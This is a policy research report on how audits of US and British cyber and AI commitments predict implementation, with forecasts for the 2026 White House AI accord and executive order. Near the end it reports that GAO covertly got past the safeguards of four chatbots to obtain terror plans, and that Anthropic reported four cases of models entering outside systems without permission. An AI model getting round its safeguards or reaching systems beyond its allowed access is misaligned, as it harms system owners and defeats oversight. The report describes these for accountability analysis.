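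GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. The choice of a new head matters a great deal because that person can stay for 15 years. The last time the post was open, a congressional commission searched for more than a year. In November 2026, members had 24 hours to suggest candidates (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handled the nomination, said each of the three earlier searches had ended with a nominee both parties supported.

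Eric Ueland, the president's nominee to head GAO, comes from OMB, which has been in open conflict with GAO. GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had appropriated, and OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called GAO "hyper partisan" (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). Two Republican senators, Thom Tillis and John Curtis, voiced doubts about the choice. At his hearing, Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had served and told senators, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*). He may well mean it. Earlier heads of GAO have criticised the presidents who nominated them, and a 15-year term would give him little reason to please anyone.

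If the Senate confirms him, Ueland will still be responsible for auditing his own recent work. Many of the cyber audits' recommendations are addressed to OMB, and GAO alone decides when to close them. A more lenient GAO could raise the implementation rate without any agency doing more. Readers of later audits can guard against this by relying more on countable facts, such as how many agencies reached a logging level by a given date, than on the labels.

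GAO is also getting smaller. It had 3,556 full-time staff in 2025 and requested funding for 3,210 in 2027, a cut of about 10 per cent. Its officials testified to Congress 47 times in the 2026 fiscal year, down from 72 in 2022. This decline began well before the change of president, so it can't all be due to the recent conflict.

Agencies may also be cooperating less with auditors. In November 2026 Government Executive reported that Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins had called GAO's findings on her department's reorganisation a partisan attack.

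Inspectors general's offices are shrinking, which will bias the record because fewer audits mean fewer recorded failures. Poor cooperation from agencies could have the opposite effect. When an agency won't hand over its records, GAO reports that it could not find evidence of the work, and readers may conclude that nobody did the work. Comparisons between commitments made before and after January 2025 are therefore unreliable, whichever period they seem to favour.

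### Does the pattern hold in Britain?

British auditors offer a useful check because they choose their subjects differently. The head of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the UK government for Parliament, has the legal right to decide which programmes to examine. Parliament's committees can suggest subjects but can't insist on them.

In *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019), the NAO examined a programme with a £1.3 billion budget and a clear lead, the Cabinet Office. This was more than the American cyber plans of the period had. The government still moved or lent 37 per cent of the money planned for the first two years to other security work, such as counter-terrorism, which delayed some projects. The Cabinet Office had not written a business case before the programme began, so the Treasury had no good way to judge how much money the programme needed.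 Halfway through, officials had high confidence about only one of the strategy's 12 intended outcomes.

The programme did achieve something measurable. The UK's share of global phishing attacks fell from 5.3 to 2.2 per cent in two years. The NAO credited the National Cyber Security Centre, which had built its own tools for blocking fake emails and could use them without waiting for every department to change its systems. This matches the American finding about tasks that one office can largely finish.

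The NAO's *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) covers work that did depend on every department. In 2022 the government had promised to make its critical functions much harder to attack by 2025, and to make all public bodies resilient to known methods of attack by 2030. The NAO reported that:

- Independent reviewers had assessed 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, including several basic protections at a low level of maturity.
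- Departments were running at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems in March 2024, and had no fully funded plan for fixing 120 of them.
- One in three cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24.

Deadlines had not been enough, as with event logging and cloud security in the United States. The British audit also gives more direct evidence than the American ones that a lack of money slowed the work, because the NAO could count the systems that lacked funding. But it did not report whether departments had fixed the funded systems any faster than the unfunded ones, which a forecaster would need to know.

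The United States and Britain have similar bureaucracies and the same software suppliers, so they are not fully independent cases. Still, the British results make it unlikely that the American pattern comes only from what Congress asks GAO to examine.

### What do researchers outside the audit offices find?

CSC 2.0 (2025) tests how long finished work lasts by reviewing, every year, the 82 recommendations of the cyber commission whose work it continues. It judged that the government had fully implemented 48 per cent of them in 2024 but only 35 per cent in 2025. Nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations lost that status within a year, the first loss on this scale. GAO's rate rose over the same period, though its change of method may explain some of the rise. Both findings can be right because GAO's annual figures don't measure reversals. The group wants its proposals adopted,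 so it has a reason to emphasize setbacks, but it had reported improvement until 2025.

Academic work on deadlines provides the comparison group that the audits lack. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by the law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, analyses a large set of federal rules from 1987 to 2003, some with legal deadlines and some without. Rules with deadlines tended to move modestly faster, but agencies working to a deadline were more likely to skip the usual public comment stage. Congress doesn't set deadlines at random, so the two groups of rules may have differed in other ways.

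An older study covers the Environmental Protection Agency, which had many deadlines set by Congress. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the agency had met about 14 per cent of its legal deadlines. This is compatible with the newer study, because a deadline can speed up a rule even if the agency misses it by a wide margin.

Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960) is the classic study of presidential orders. Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, examined three orders that officials obeyed promptly: Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur, his seizure of the steel mills, and Eisenhower's dispatch of troops to Little Rock to enforce school desegregation. He found that five conditions favoured compliance. Officials were sure that the president himself had spoken, the order was clear, the public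 knew about it, its recipients controlled everything they needed to carry it out, and they believed the president had the right to give it.

Neustadt studied very few cases and chose ones in which the orders worked, so his sample was biased in the opposite direction from the auditors'. His fourth condition is still very close to the best explanation of the 2021 cyber order's results, though he reached it sixty years earlier from dramatic events unrelated to computers.

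### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

In the grades below, "strong" would require comparisons of similar tasks with and without the feature. "Moderate" means that several independent sources agree but there is no clean comparison. "Weak" means that there are only a few cases or that the cases conflict.

| Feature | What the evidence supports | Grade | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
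| Task type | Agencies finish a task more often when the responsible office controls what it needs | Moderate, and the best of the five | Such tasks are usually easier too |
| Money | Shortages of money or staff slow changes to computer systems | Moderate | No auditor has compared funded and unfunded work directly |
| Money | A budget is enough to produce a good result | Weak | EINSTEIN and the first British programme both had one |
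| Lead | Agencies start late when they don't know their roles | Moderate | The main case is the 2009 review |
| Lead | A vacant post or a lead without legal powers causes delay | Weak | Work continued in 2023 despite the vacancy |
| Legal basis | A statute helps a commitment survive a change of president | Moderate | Officials can still delay or narrow what the statute requires |
| Legal basis | A statute gets the work done on time | Weak | Agencies often miss legal deadlines |
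| Date | A date gets the work done sooner | Weak to moderate | Only the study of federal rules had a real comparison group, and the effect was modest |

The date's low grade understates its use to a forecaster, who can't check a forecast without one.

Adding up a commitment's grades into a score out of five would be a mistake, because a president who badly wants something done tends to supply the date, the money and the lead together, and the score would count that interest three times. When the features conflict, task type deserves the most weight. An undated memo that one office can write is more likely to be carried out than a dated and funded change that every department must make to its own systems.

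## What have auditors found about US commitments on AI?

GAO's two best-known AI audits reached different results, largely because of the kinds of duty GAO chose to check. In December 2023 it found that more than half of the large civilian agencies had not met all their AI duties. Nine months later it found that agencies had met all 13 duties it examined. Nearly all the duties in both audits concern how the government itself uses AI.

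GAO gives most of its reports on the subject the same main title, so the dates are the easiest way to tell them apart.

### The first orders and the first law

President Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term. The first, in February 2019, promoted research. The second, in December 2020, set principles for agencies' use of AI and required them to list their uses. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month, which required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI.

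*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), by the Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, was the first systematic check of all three documents. The researchers broke the orders and the Act into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that the government had carried out each one. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent. They also looked for lists of AI uses at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half, including some that clearly used machine learning, had published none.

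The researchers relied on public evidence, so they counted an agency as failing if it had done the work but kept it private. GAO can demand records, so its audit was a useful check on their findings. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 civilian agencies and left out the Defense Department, which GAO had audited separately. Ten agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them individually, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

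Twenty of the 23 agencies together reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, about 200 of which were already running. Only five gave complete information on every use. Two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI.

The Stanford team counted requirements and GAO counted agencies, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But GAO had far better access and still found that most agencies were behind, so compliance that agencies didn't make public probably doesn't explain much of the Stanford result.

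### OMB's late guidance

GAO also found that OMB had not issued the guidance that the AI in Government Act required by September 2021. OMB issued it on 28 March 2024, about two and a half years late.

The delay held up other work, because agencies had to write plans for following the guidance and couldn't do so until it existed.

OMB issued its guidance on agencies' use of AI on 28 March 2024, 30 months after the deadline set by law but on the last day allowed by Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and it gave OMB 150 days to issue the guidance.

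This complicates the earlier finding that agencies usually finish tasks a single office can do by itself. OMB didn't need access to anyone else's computers to write this memo, but it was still late, as it later was with the encryption guidance that another law required. The most likely explanation is that OMB works for the president, who wanted the memo in 2023, while Congress had no easy way to hurry it. AI was also much more prominent by then, and OMB had presumably done some of the drafting before the order. Even so, an office that controls everything it needs may do nothing for years if its superiors don't care about the task.

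The guidance also lacked the template for agency plans that the Act required OMB to provide. OMB had not provided one by May 2024, so GAO kept its recommendation open.

### Four recommendations out of 35

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in its December 2023 report. By April 2026 it had recorded four as implemented and 31 as open.

| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
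| Government-wide steps by OMB, the White House science office and the government's personnel office | 6 | 3 |
| Plans and reviews by individual agencies | 14 | 1 |
| Complete and accurate lists of AI uses | 15 | 0 |

That is 11 per cent after 28 months, far behind the usual rate of about three quarters within four years.

The figure probably understates what agencies have done. Most of GAO's notes on the open items date from 2024, when many agencies promised to finish by about the end of that year. Some may have done so without sending proof. One open item belongs to the US Agency for International Development, which the administration has since dismantled. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the same four as of July 2025.

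The hardest thing for agencies to get right is the list of their AI uses. The office that compiles it depends on every bureau to report its own uses, and the instructions can change from one year to the next. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs both sent GAO new lists that still had gaps, and the Transportation Department sent one that followed the previous year's instructions.

In July 2025 GAO still counted the December 2020 order and a 2020 OMB memo on regulating AI among agencies' current obligations, so repeal doesn't explain the open items either.

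In one of the four implemented recommendations, GAO asked OMB to publish a schedule of its work on AI policy. GAO closed the recommendation because President Biden's 2023 order listed tasks for OMB with deadlines. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but GAO still labels the recommendation "Closed – Implemented".

### Thirteen out of thirteen

The perfect score comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the September 2024 audit of Executive Order 14110. The order contained more than 100 requirements for agencies, and GAO picked those that passed three tests:

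- They were due by the end of March 2024.
- They affected the management of AI, or the hiring of AI specialists, across the whole government.
- They had clear deliverables.

These criteria were sensible for an audit, but they favoured tasks that agencies were likely to finish. The order's deadlines ran from 30 to 540 days, and GAO examined only tasks due within the first 150. Requiring a clear deliverable excluded the kind of broad goal that agencies had struggled with after the 2009 cyber review.

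Many of the 13 requirements were small. The White House had to set up a council and a task force. The personnel office had to review whether agencies needed more flexibility in hiring, and to "consider" a type of appointment that avoids the normal competition. A board that funds technology projects had to consider giving priority to AI, and an agency can meet this kind of requirement by discussing the option in a meeting.

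GAO did not mark agencies down for being late. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, had until January 2024 to publish a framework for prioritising new technologies in the security review for cloud services. It published the framework on 27 June, five months late and during GAO's audit, and GAO rated the requirement as fully implemented.

The result is evidence that agencies did the early management tasks, but not that they met the other 90 or so requirements. It resembles the result under the 2021 cyber order, when offices completed 49 of 54 leadership tasks, and for much the same reason. GAO began this audit on its own initiative, so Congress's tendency to request audits of troubled programmes didn't affect it.

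### What outlasted the order?

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A second order that month called for revisions to OMB's memos on using AI and on buying it, and OMB replaced both in April. GAO did not trace each of the 13 products, but its later reports show what happened to some.

| Product of the 2023 order | What became of it |
|---|---|
| OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI | OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
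| Council of agencies' chief AI officers | OMB kept it, with a duty to convene it before 2 July 2025 |
| Instructions for listing AI uses | Agencies must still make a list every year |
| White House AI Council, and a task force on AI talent | Neither is among the ten oversight and advisory groups GAO listed in September 2025 |
| GSA's cloud framework, and priority for AI in technology funding | Unclear |
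| Six items on hiring, pay and recruitment | Unclear |

Three of the 13 clearly continued in some form, and two of them are required by law. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its guidance every two years until 2037, and a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, requires the lists. The third, the council, is required only by OMB's memo. It continued because the new administration wanted it, and GAO was still suggesting it as a forum for agencies in March 2026.

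As with the Biden cyber plan, the new administration's priorities mattered a great deal, even where a law applied. The Act required OMB to have some guidance, but the new memo, whose title begins with "Accelerating", shows how much room a new administration had to rewrite it.

Some of the unclear items were one-time tasks, such as the personnel office's review of hiring rules. The staff whom agencies recruited could have stayed, but the prospects for that were poor. The US Digital Service, which shared responsibility for the recruitment plans, became the US DOGE Service in January 2025, with a mission to cut costs.

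### Ninety-four duties and ten groups

In September 2025, GAO again reviewed federal AI requirements. In five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memos, it found 94 current requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. OMB was responsible for 15. Four of these had no due date, including a new duty to give agencies templates for their AI strategies and for their plans to comply with the new guidance. Agencies had been waiting for templates since the 2020 Act.

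GAO set out to describe these duties, so its count of 94 doesn't show how many of them agencies have met. The list is useful mainly to later auditors, who can check agencies against it.

GAO also found ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI. Several have similar jobs. For example, a select committee, a committee on science and technology and a working group all coordinate federal research, though the science and technology committee covers more than AI. GAO did not say whether this overlap caused confusion. It took its descriptions of the groups largely from laws, charters and websites, which can't show whether a group still meets.

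OMB and the White House science office both declined to meet GAO's auditors for this report. The science office sent written comments, but OMB did not respond when GAO asked for its views on the draft. This matters because many of the duties are OMB's, and auditors who can't question the responsible office have to work from published documents, as the Stanford researchers did.

Meanwhile, agencies have more AI to keep track of. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a July report on generative AI, found that the number of reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

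### Privacy and purchasing

Two audits in 2026 looked at whether OMB's new guidance was adequate and whether agencies were following it.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), GAO assembled a panel of experts to identify the privacy problems that agencies face when they use AI, such as the risk that a system reveals personal information from the data its developers used. GAO then compared OMB's guidance with ten challenges the panel had raised and found that it fully addressed two, the need for staff with better skills and the need to expand AI systems quickly with privacy protections in place.

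The other eight included how to audit a model that contains sensitive data, how to measure the effect on privacy, and how to make sure the public understands what it is consenting to. GAO made two recommendations, both of which are open. OMB gave no comments.

GAO assessed the text of OMB's guidance against a standard that came from GAO's panel. No law required OMB to cover the ten challenges, so the result doesn't show that OMB broke a commitment. But it suggests that an agency could follow the guidance faithfully and still have no direction on most of the problems experts worry about.

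The April report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), is closer to a test of whether agencies carry out instructions. In April 2025, OMB said that GSA would build an online collection where agencies should share what they learned from buying AI. GAO studied 13 purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA, and examined 44 contracts and agreements, some from as early as 2018.

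None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons to share. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it. The agencies had received OMB's instruction but had not yet added it to the rules their buyers follow. Even GSA, the agency responsible for the collection, had no such rule.

GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't represent all federal AI purchases. The finding about policies generalizes better, because a department's policy applies to all its buyers.

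### The Pentagon's responsible AI programme

The Defense Department has the AI plan that most resembles the cyber plans. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and published a strategy in 2022 with 64 lines of effort, each assigned to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets policy. The military services and defence agencies do most of the work and must find their own staff and money for it.

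In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on this programme, described problems with collaboration and staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the chief officer's team had filled three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions by February 2026. A working council that was supposed to coordinate the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's text.

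Officials said the lapse made it harder for the Joint Staff to coordinate its work under the 2022 plan and for the Air Force to learn what other parts of the department were doing. This is better evidence about unclear leadership than the cyber record offers, because the complaints came from people doing the work and concerned a known gap of several months. It is still their own account, and GAO could not compare the lapse with an otherwise identical period when the council met.

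The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define the council's roles and meeting schedule and to deal with the staffing shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI. Auditors make that kind of suggestion when they doubt that asking the agency again will work.

The programme's aim has also changed. The department's January 2026 AI strategy stresses speed and defines responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Because the 2022 programme kept its name, an auditor who reports in 2028 that "responsible AI" continued will need to specify which version of the programme they mean.

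### What inspectors general have found

Inspectors general each look at a single agency, so they see more detail. Two of their reports from September 2026 cover the rules in OMB's April 2025 memo.

The Small Business Administration had no final AI strategy, although GAO says agencies were to publish one by 30 September 2025. It had also not convened its AI governance board, and it published its first list of AI uses in March 2026, two months late. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a disagreement that shows why such lists are hard to audit. The agency had left off its list a model it was testing to find fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought the model was "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards, because it could flag people's loans as fraudulent, but managers disagreed.

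The agency agreed to all six recommendations. It had met the 2023 deadline for event logging, so its success with one set of OMB rules did not predict success with the next.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the records for five uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found that four had no documents on testing. Staff said that they had checked the quality of the data in every case but had not made it a priority to record the checks, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). They may well be right, but nobody outside the team can confirm it. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The agency promised to finish the assessments for its high-impact systems by November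 2026.

Five cases at one agency and one advisory about another are too little evidence to estimate a rate, but they add to GAO's work by explaining some of the blank entries. Staff at one agency say the work was done but not recorded, while managers at the other dispute that the rule applies.

### The audits barely touch commercial models

Almost everything above concerns lists, plans, councils and purchasing rules inside the government. An agency could meet all 94 requirements without making the most capable commercial models any safer, except perhaps through its contract terms.

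The 2023 order's first stated principle was the safety and security of AI technology, and it told the Commerce Department to make companies report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. The department proposed a rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final. GAO found that all 13 requirements it checked were met, but it drew them from other parts of the order, so that finding doesn't cover the reporting requirement.

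GAO has come closest to the subject with *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November 2026, which reports that GAO covertly tested the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got past all four. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who has signed several of its AI reports, said the work was something of a departure from the office's usual reviews of government functions, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO did not check whether anyone had kept a commitment. The companies sent comments, but the law that gives a federal agency 180 days to answer GAO's recommendations does not apply to them.

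## Which present AI safety commitments are likely to be carried out?

The six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026 will probably hire outside auditors roughly on time, because each can do so by signing a contract. The public is much less likely to learn what the auditors find. It is harder to forecast whether agencies will carry out their duties, partly because the government has kept a key document confidential.

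### Who promised what to whom?

Some of these commitments are duties the president has given to agencies, and GAO can audit those. Others are promises made by companies, and GAO generally has no right to see company records.

The oldest is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, formally the US federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025), in which the White House recommends actions to agencies. Several of them concern security:

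- Homeland Security should set up a centre through which companies and agencies share warnings about threats to AI systems.
- CISA should revise its playbooks for handling cyber incidents so that they cover AI.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office inside NIST, should evaluate the most capable models for national security risks.

Most of the items are assigned to an agency, but none of those has a date, much like the departments' tasks in the 2003 cyber strategy. The plan contains no commitments from companies.

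President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' computers. It gave the Treasury the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the fixes, with voluntary help from industry. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August by Latham & Watkins's (2026) count, to design a framework that gives the government early access to the most capable models.

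The framework is voluntary. A developer may ask whether a new model is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer may then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, so even one day of access would fit the terms. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

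The companies' promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

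The Accord set no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed some with the White House in early December. The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, which is a weaker promise than the others.

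CAISI's position also differs because its work depends on both agencies and companies. No act of Congress created it. The Commerce Department set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's 2023 order on AI. In June 2025 the department renamed it and gave it a new mandate as industry's main contact in the government for testing models. Companies take part voluntarily. Its funding comes from NIST's yearly appropriation, in which Congress allowed up to $10 million for the predecessor in 2024. The State of Brand, a trade site, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 model assessments, a figure best treated as rough.

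### How do the commitments score?

The table uses "full", "part" and "none" as GAO's 2004 grid did. For legal basis, "full" means a statute written for the purpose, and "part" means an executive order or an agency's general powers. For the outside checker, "full" means somebody independent can demand the records. For money, "part" means someone can pay but has not identified a sum.

| Commitment | Lead | Date | Discrete product | Money | Outcome measure | Legal basis | Outside checker |
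|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan: security items | full | none | part | none | none | none | full |
| June order: agencies' cyber tasks | full | full | part | none | none | part | full |
| June order: early access to models | part | full | full | none | none | part | part |
| Accord: outside auditors | full | full | full | part | none | none | part |
| Accord: minimum standards | full | full | part | part | none | none | part |
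| CAISI: testing of models | full | none | part | part | none | part | full |

Some of the June order's tasks are rated only "part" for their product because they are impossible to fail. For instance, the Secretary of War must "prioritize" the defence of the department's systems by taking appropriate action. The order also provides no new money. Agencies must carry it out subject to the availability of appropriations, and OMB must find out whether existing grant programmes have money available.

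The early access framework is rated "part" for its lead because three bodies share the job and several more advise them. The order lists Commerce only as a consulted party, but *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Commerce manages the reviews and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put top models through them. An auditor who starts with the Treasury, as the order suggests, might therefore be asking the wrong department.

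None of the six has an outcome measure. One candidate is the number of times a year that a company's models get into outside computer systems without permission. Companies are supposed to prevent this under the Accord, and Anthropic has reported four such cases, according to Mascellino. The count would have the same flaw as the government's incident totals, since a company that watches its models closely will find more cases. But if six companies reported using the same definition, the public could still compare their counts.

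The scores shouldn't be added up. The best predictor of completion is whether the responsible body controls everything it needs, which has no column of its own because it overlaps with the others. A company can do all its Accord tasks by itself. But the Treasury's clearinghouse is useless unless software makers cooperate, the Action Plan's threat-sharing centre needs members, and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over.

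### The outside auditors, column by column

The promise to hire an outside auditor is the only one that scores "full" for lead, date and product, so its grades are worth checking.

Each company is responsible for its own auditor, but responsibility within the government is less clear. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force, and Sean Cairncross, then the cyber director, would run the working group on the Accord. Cairncross has since left, and Clayton is standing in for him. This matters little for whether companies hire auditors, but more for whether the government notices if one doesn't.

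The date is exact, so a journalist can ask all six companies on 1 January whether they met it. But it isn't a legal deadline, and the White House and the companies could quickly agree on a new one.

A signed contract with an auditor is a discrete product, but its contents are less clearly specified. The Accord asks for "independent assessments" of whether the controls work as intended, but Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on 31 December could report in March or in 2028.

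The rating for funding is "part" because none of the companies has announced a budget. This is harsh, because they are some of the richest companies in the world and a lack of money would not convincingly explain a failure by any of them to carry out its commitments.

The grade on the outcome measure is "none". An auditor can find that every control operates as intended even when the controls are too weak.

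The grade for legal basis is the most disputed. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Semafor called it nonbinding in a report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to Curi, Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law. They are partly right, because a listed company that hid a damning audit from investors could face expensive lawsuits. But securities law mainly punishes misleading statements, so a company that hired no auditor and disclosed that would face little legal risk under it.

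Consumer law might help in a similar way. In 2023, after seven AI companies made promises to the Biden White House, an article in Tech Policy Press argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use its powers against deception to hold companies to them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now another of the task force's vice chairs and attended the meeting that produced the December dates, so he would have to enforce promises he had helped to arrange. "None" therefore seems fair, though it slightly understates the promise's legal weight.

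The outside checker is rated "part" because an auditor will check the company, but nobody checks the choice of auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the question is a good one because the Accord does not define "independent". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

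So the row supports a confident forecast that the companies will hire auditors and a much weaker one about what the auditors will do.

### What is likely to happen?

In the forecasts below, "likely" means roughly a 75% chance and "unlikely" roughly a 25% chance. The forecasts are judgments based on the record, not calculations.

| Forecast | Judgment | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Completion** | | |
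| At least five of the six companies confirm an outside auditor by 31 January 2027 | Likely | Two or more have not confirmed one by then |
| At least five say by 31 March 2027 that they have minimum standards | Likely | Two or more have not said so by then |
| The task force gives the president recommendations by 31 March 2027 | Likely | No official account of any recommendations by then |
| **Adoption** | | |
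| At most two of the six publish an auditor's conclusions by the end of 2027 | Likely | Three or more publish them |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep submitting their strongest models for government review through 2027 | Likely | One of them releases a new top model without a review |
| Most of the six regularly send warnings to the Action Plan's threat-sharing centre by the end of 2027 | Unlikely | An audit or official figures show that they do |
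| **Durability** | | |
| The June 2026 order is still in force, unamended, on 20 January 2030 | Unlikely | It is |
| An office at NIST still tests the most capable models at the end of 2029, under whatever name | Likely | Commerce has closed it and NIST has no successor |
| The White House publishes an update on compliance with the Accord during 2029 | Unlikely | It does |

The completion forecasts allow a month or two of lateness because the past record does too. Offices finished about nine in ten of the leadership tasks under the 2021 cyber order, but GAO's count includes tasks finished late. The companies' tasks are easier than many of those, and a late company would stand out on a named list of six. The minimum standards are a little less certain because a company's staff must first agree on what the minimum is, but each company writes its own and can choose one it already meets.

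The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. It has to reconcile officials who disagree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged some oversight, whereas Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is building the system for companies to report incidents, is wary of anything that slows development, according to Curi. They will probably still produce a document, because officials who disagree can usually agree on a vague one.

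The completion forecasts leave out the Action Plan because its items have no deadlines. Agencies will probably produce the documents it asks for, as they did after the 2009 review, but there is no date by which that forecast could be proved wrong.

Companies' record on earlier promises is the best guide to whether they will carry out their present ones, and it is discouraging. An article in Tech Policy Press observed that the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 were vague about accountability, enforcement and timelines. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on those promises and found that the average company earned about half the available points, with wide differences between companies. The scores counted only what companies had disclosed, so the true average may be higher. The Accord improves on some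 earlier commitments. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* required companies only to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate", while the Accord requires its signatories to hire an outside evaluator.

No company has promised to publish an audit. A company with a good result will want to publish it, and its rivals may then feel pressure to publish theirs. This is the most plausible way the forecast could be wrong.

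The early access reviews look more likely to be carried out than their voluntary status would suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, Fortune (2026) reported, and they have already used the reviews. The companies also have reason to fear refusing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Brookings called this use of export controls a "kill switch". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a wider pattern of interventions in single companies with few published standards. A company that thinks the government can stop a release will probably show it the model first.

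The threat-sharing centre has no such pressure behind it. It closely resembles Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's voluntary service for sharing threat data, which lost most of its participants. The forecast is therefore "unlikely". It is not lower because a few large AI companies may find it easier to share than hundreds of small organisations did.

**Durability.** Only three of the 13 tasks that GAO had found complete under President Biden's AI order clearly continued after President Trump revoked it. The next president, who takes office in January 2029, will probably want their own AI policy, whichever party they belong to. They might tighten the June order instead of repealing it, so the forecast covers both amendment and repeal.

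CAISI has already survived one change of president, though it lost its old name and part of its purpose. Both parties find it useful for the government to be able to test models. Because CAISI's legal basis is weak, its mandate could easily change again, so an auditor in 2029 will have to check what the office tests for as well as whether it exists.

The Accord is the most fragile of these commitments. No agency is legally required to track it, and the task force's window closes 12 days after the last of the December dates. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while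 David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled.

If Congress codifies it, the durability forecasts should change. There are existing laws to build on, and a memo from LawAI, a legal research institute, identifies the Defense Production Act, export rules and conditions on federal funding as promising. But the legislative proposal from the White House (2026) would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, and Congress has not enacted it. The task force did not discuss new rules at its first meeting. That same week, its leaders had warned companies that slow reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated", without stating the consequences.

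### Would a law do better?

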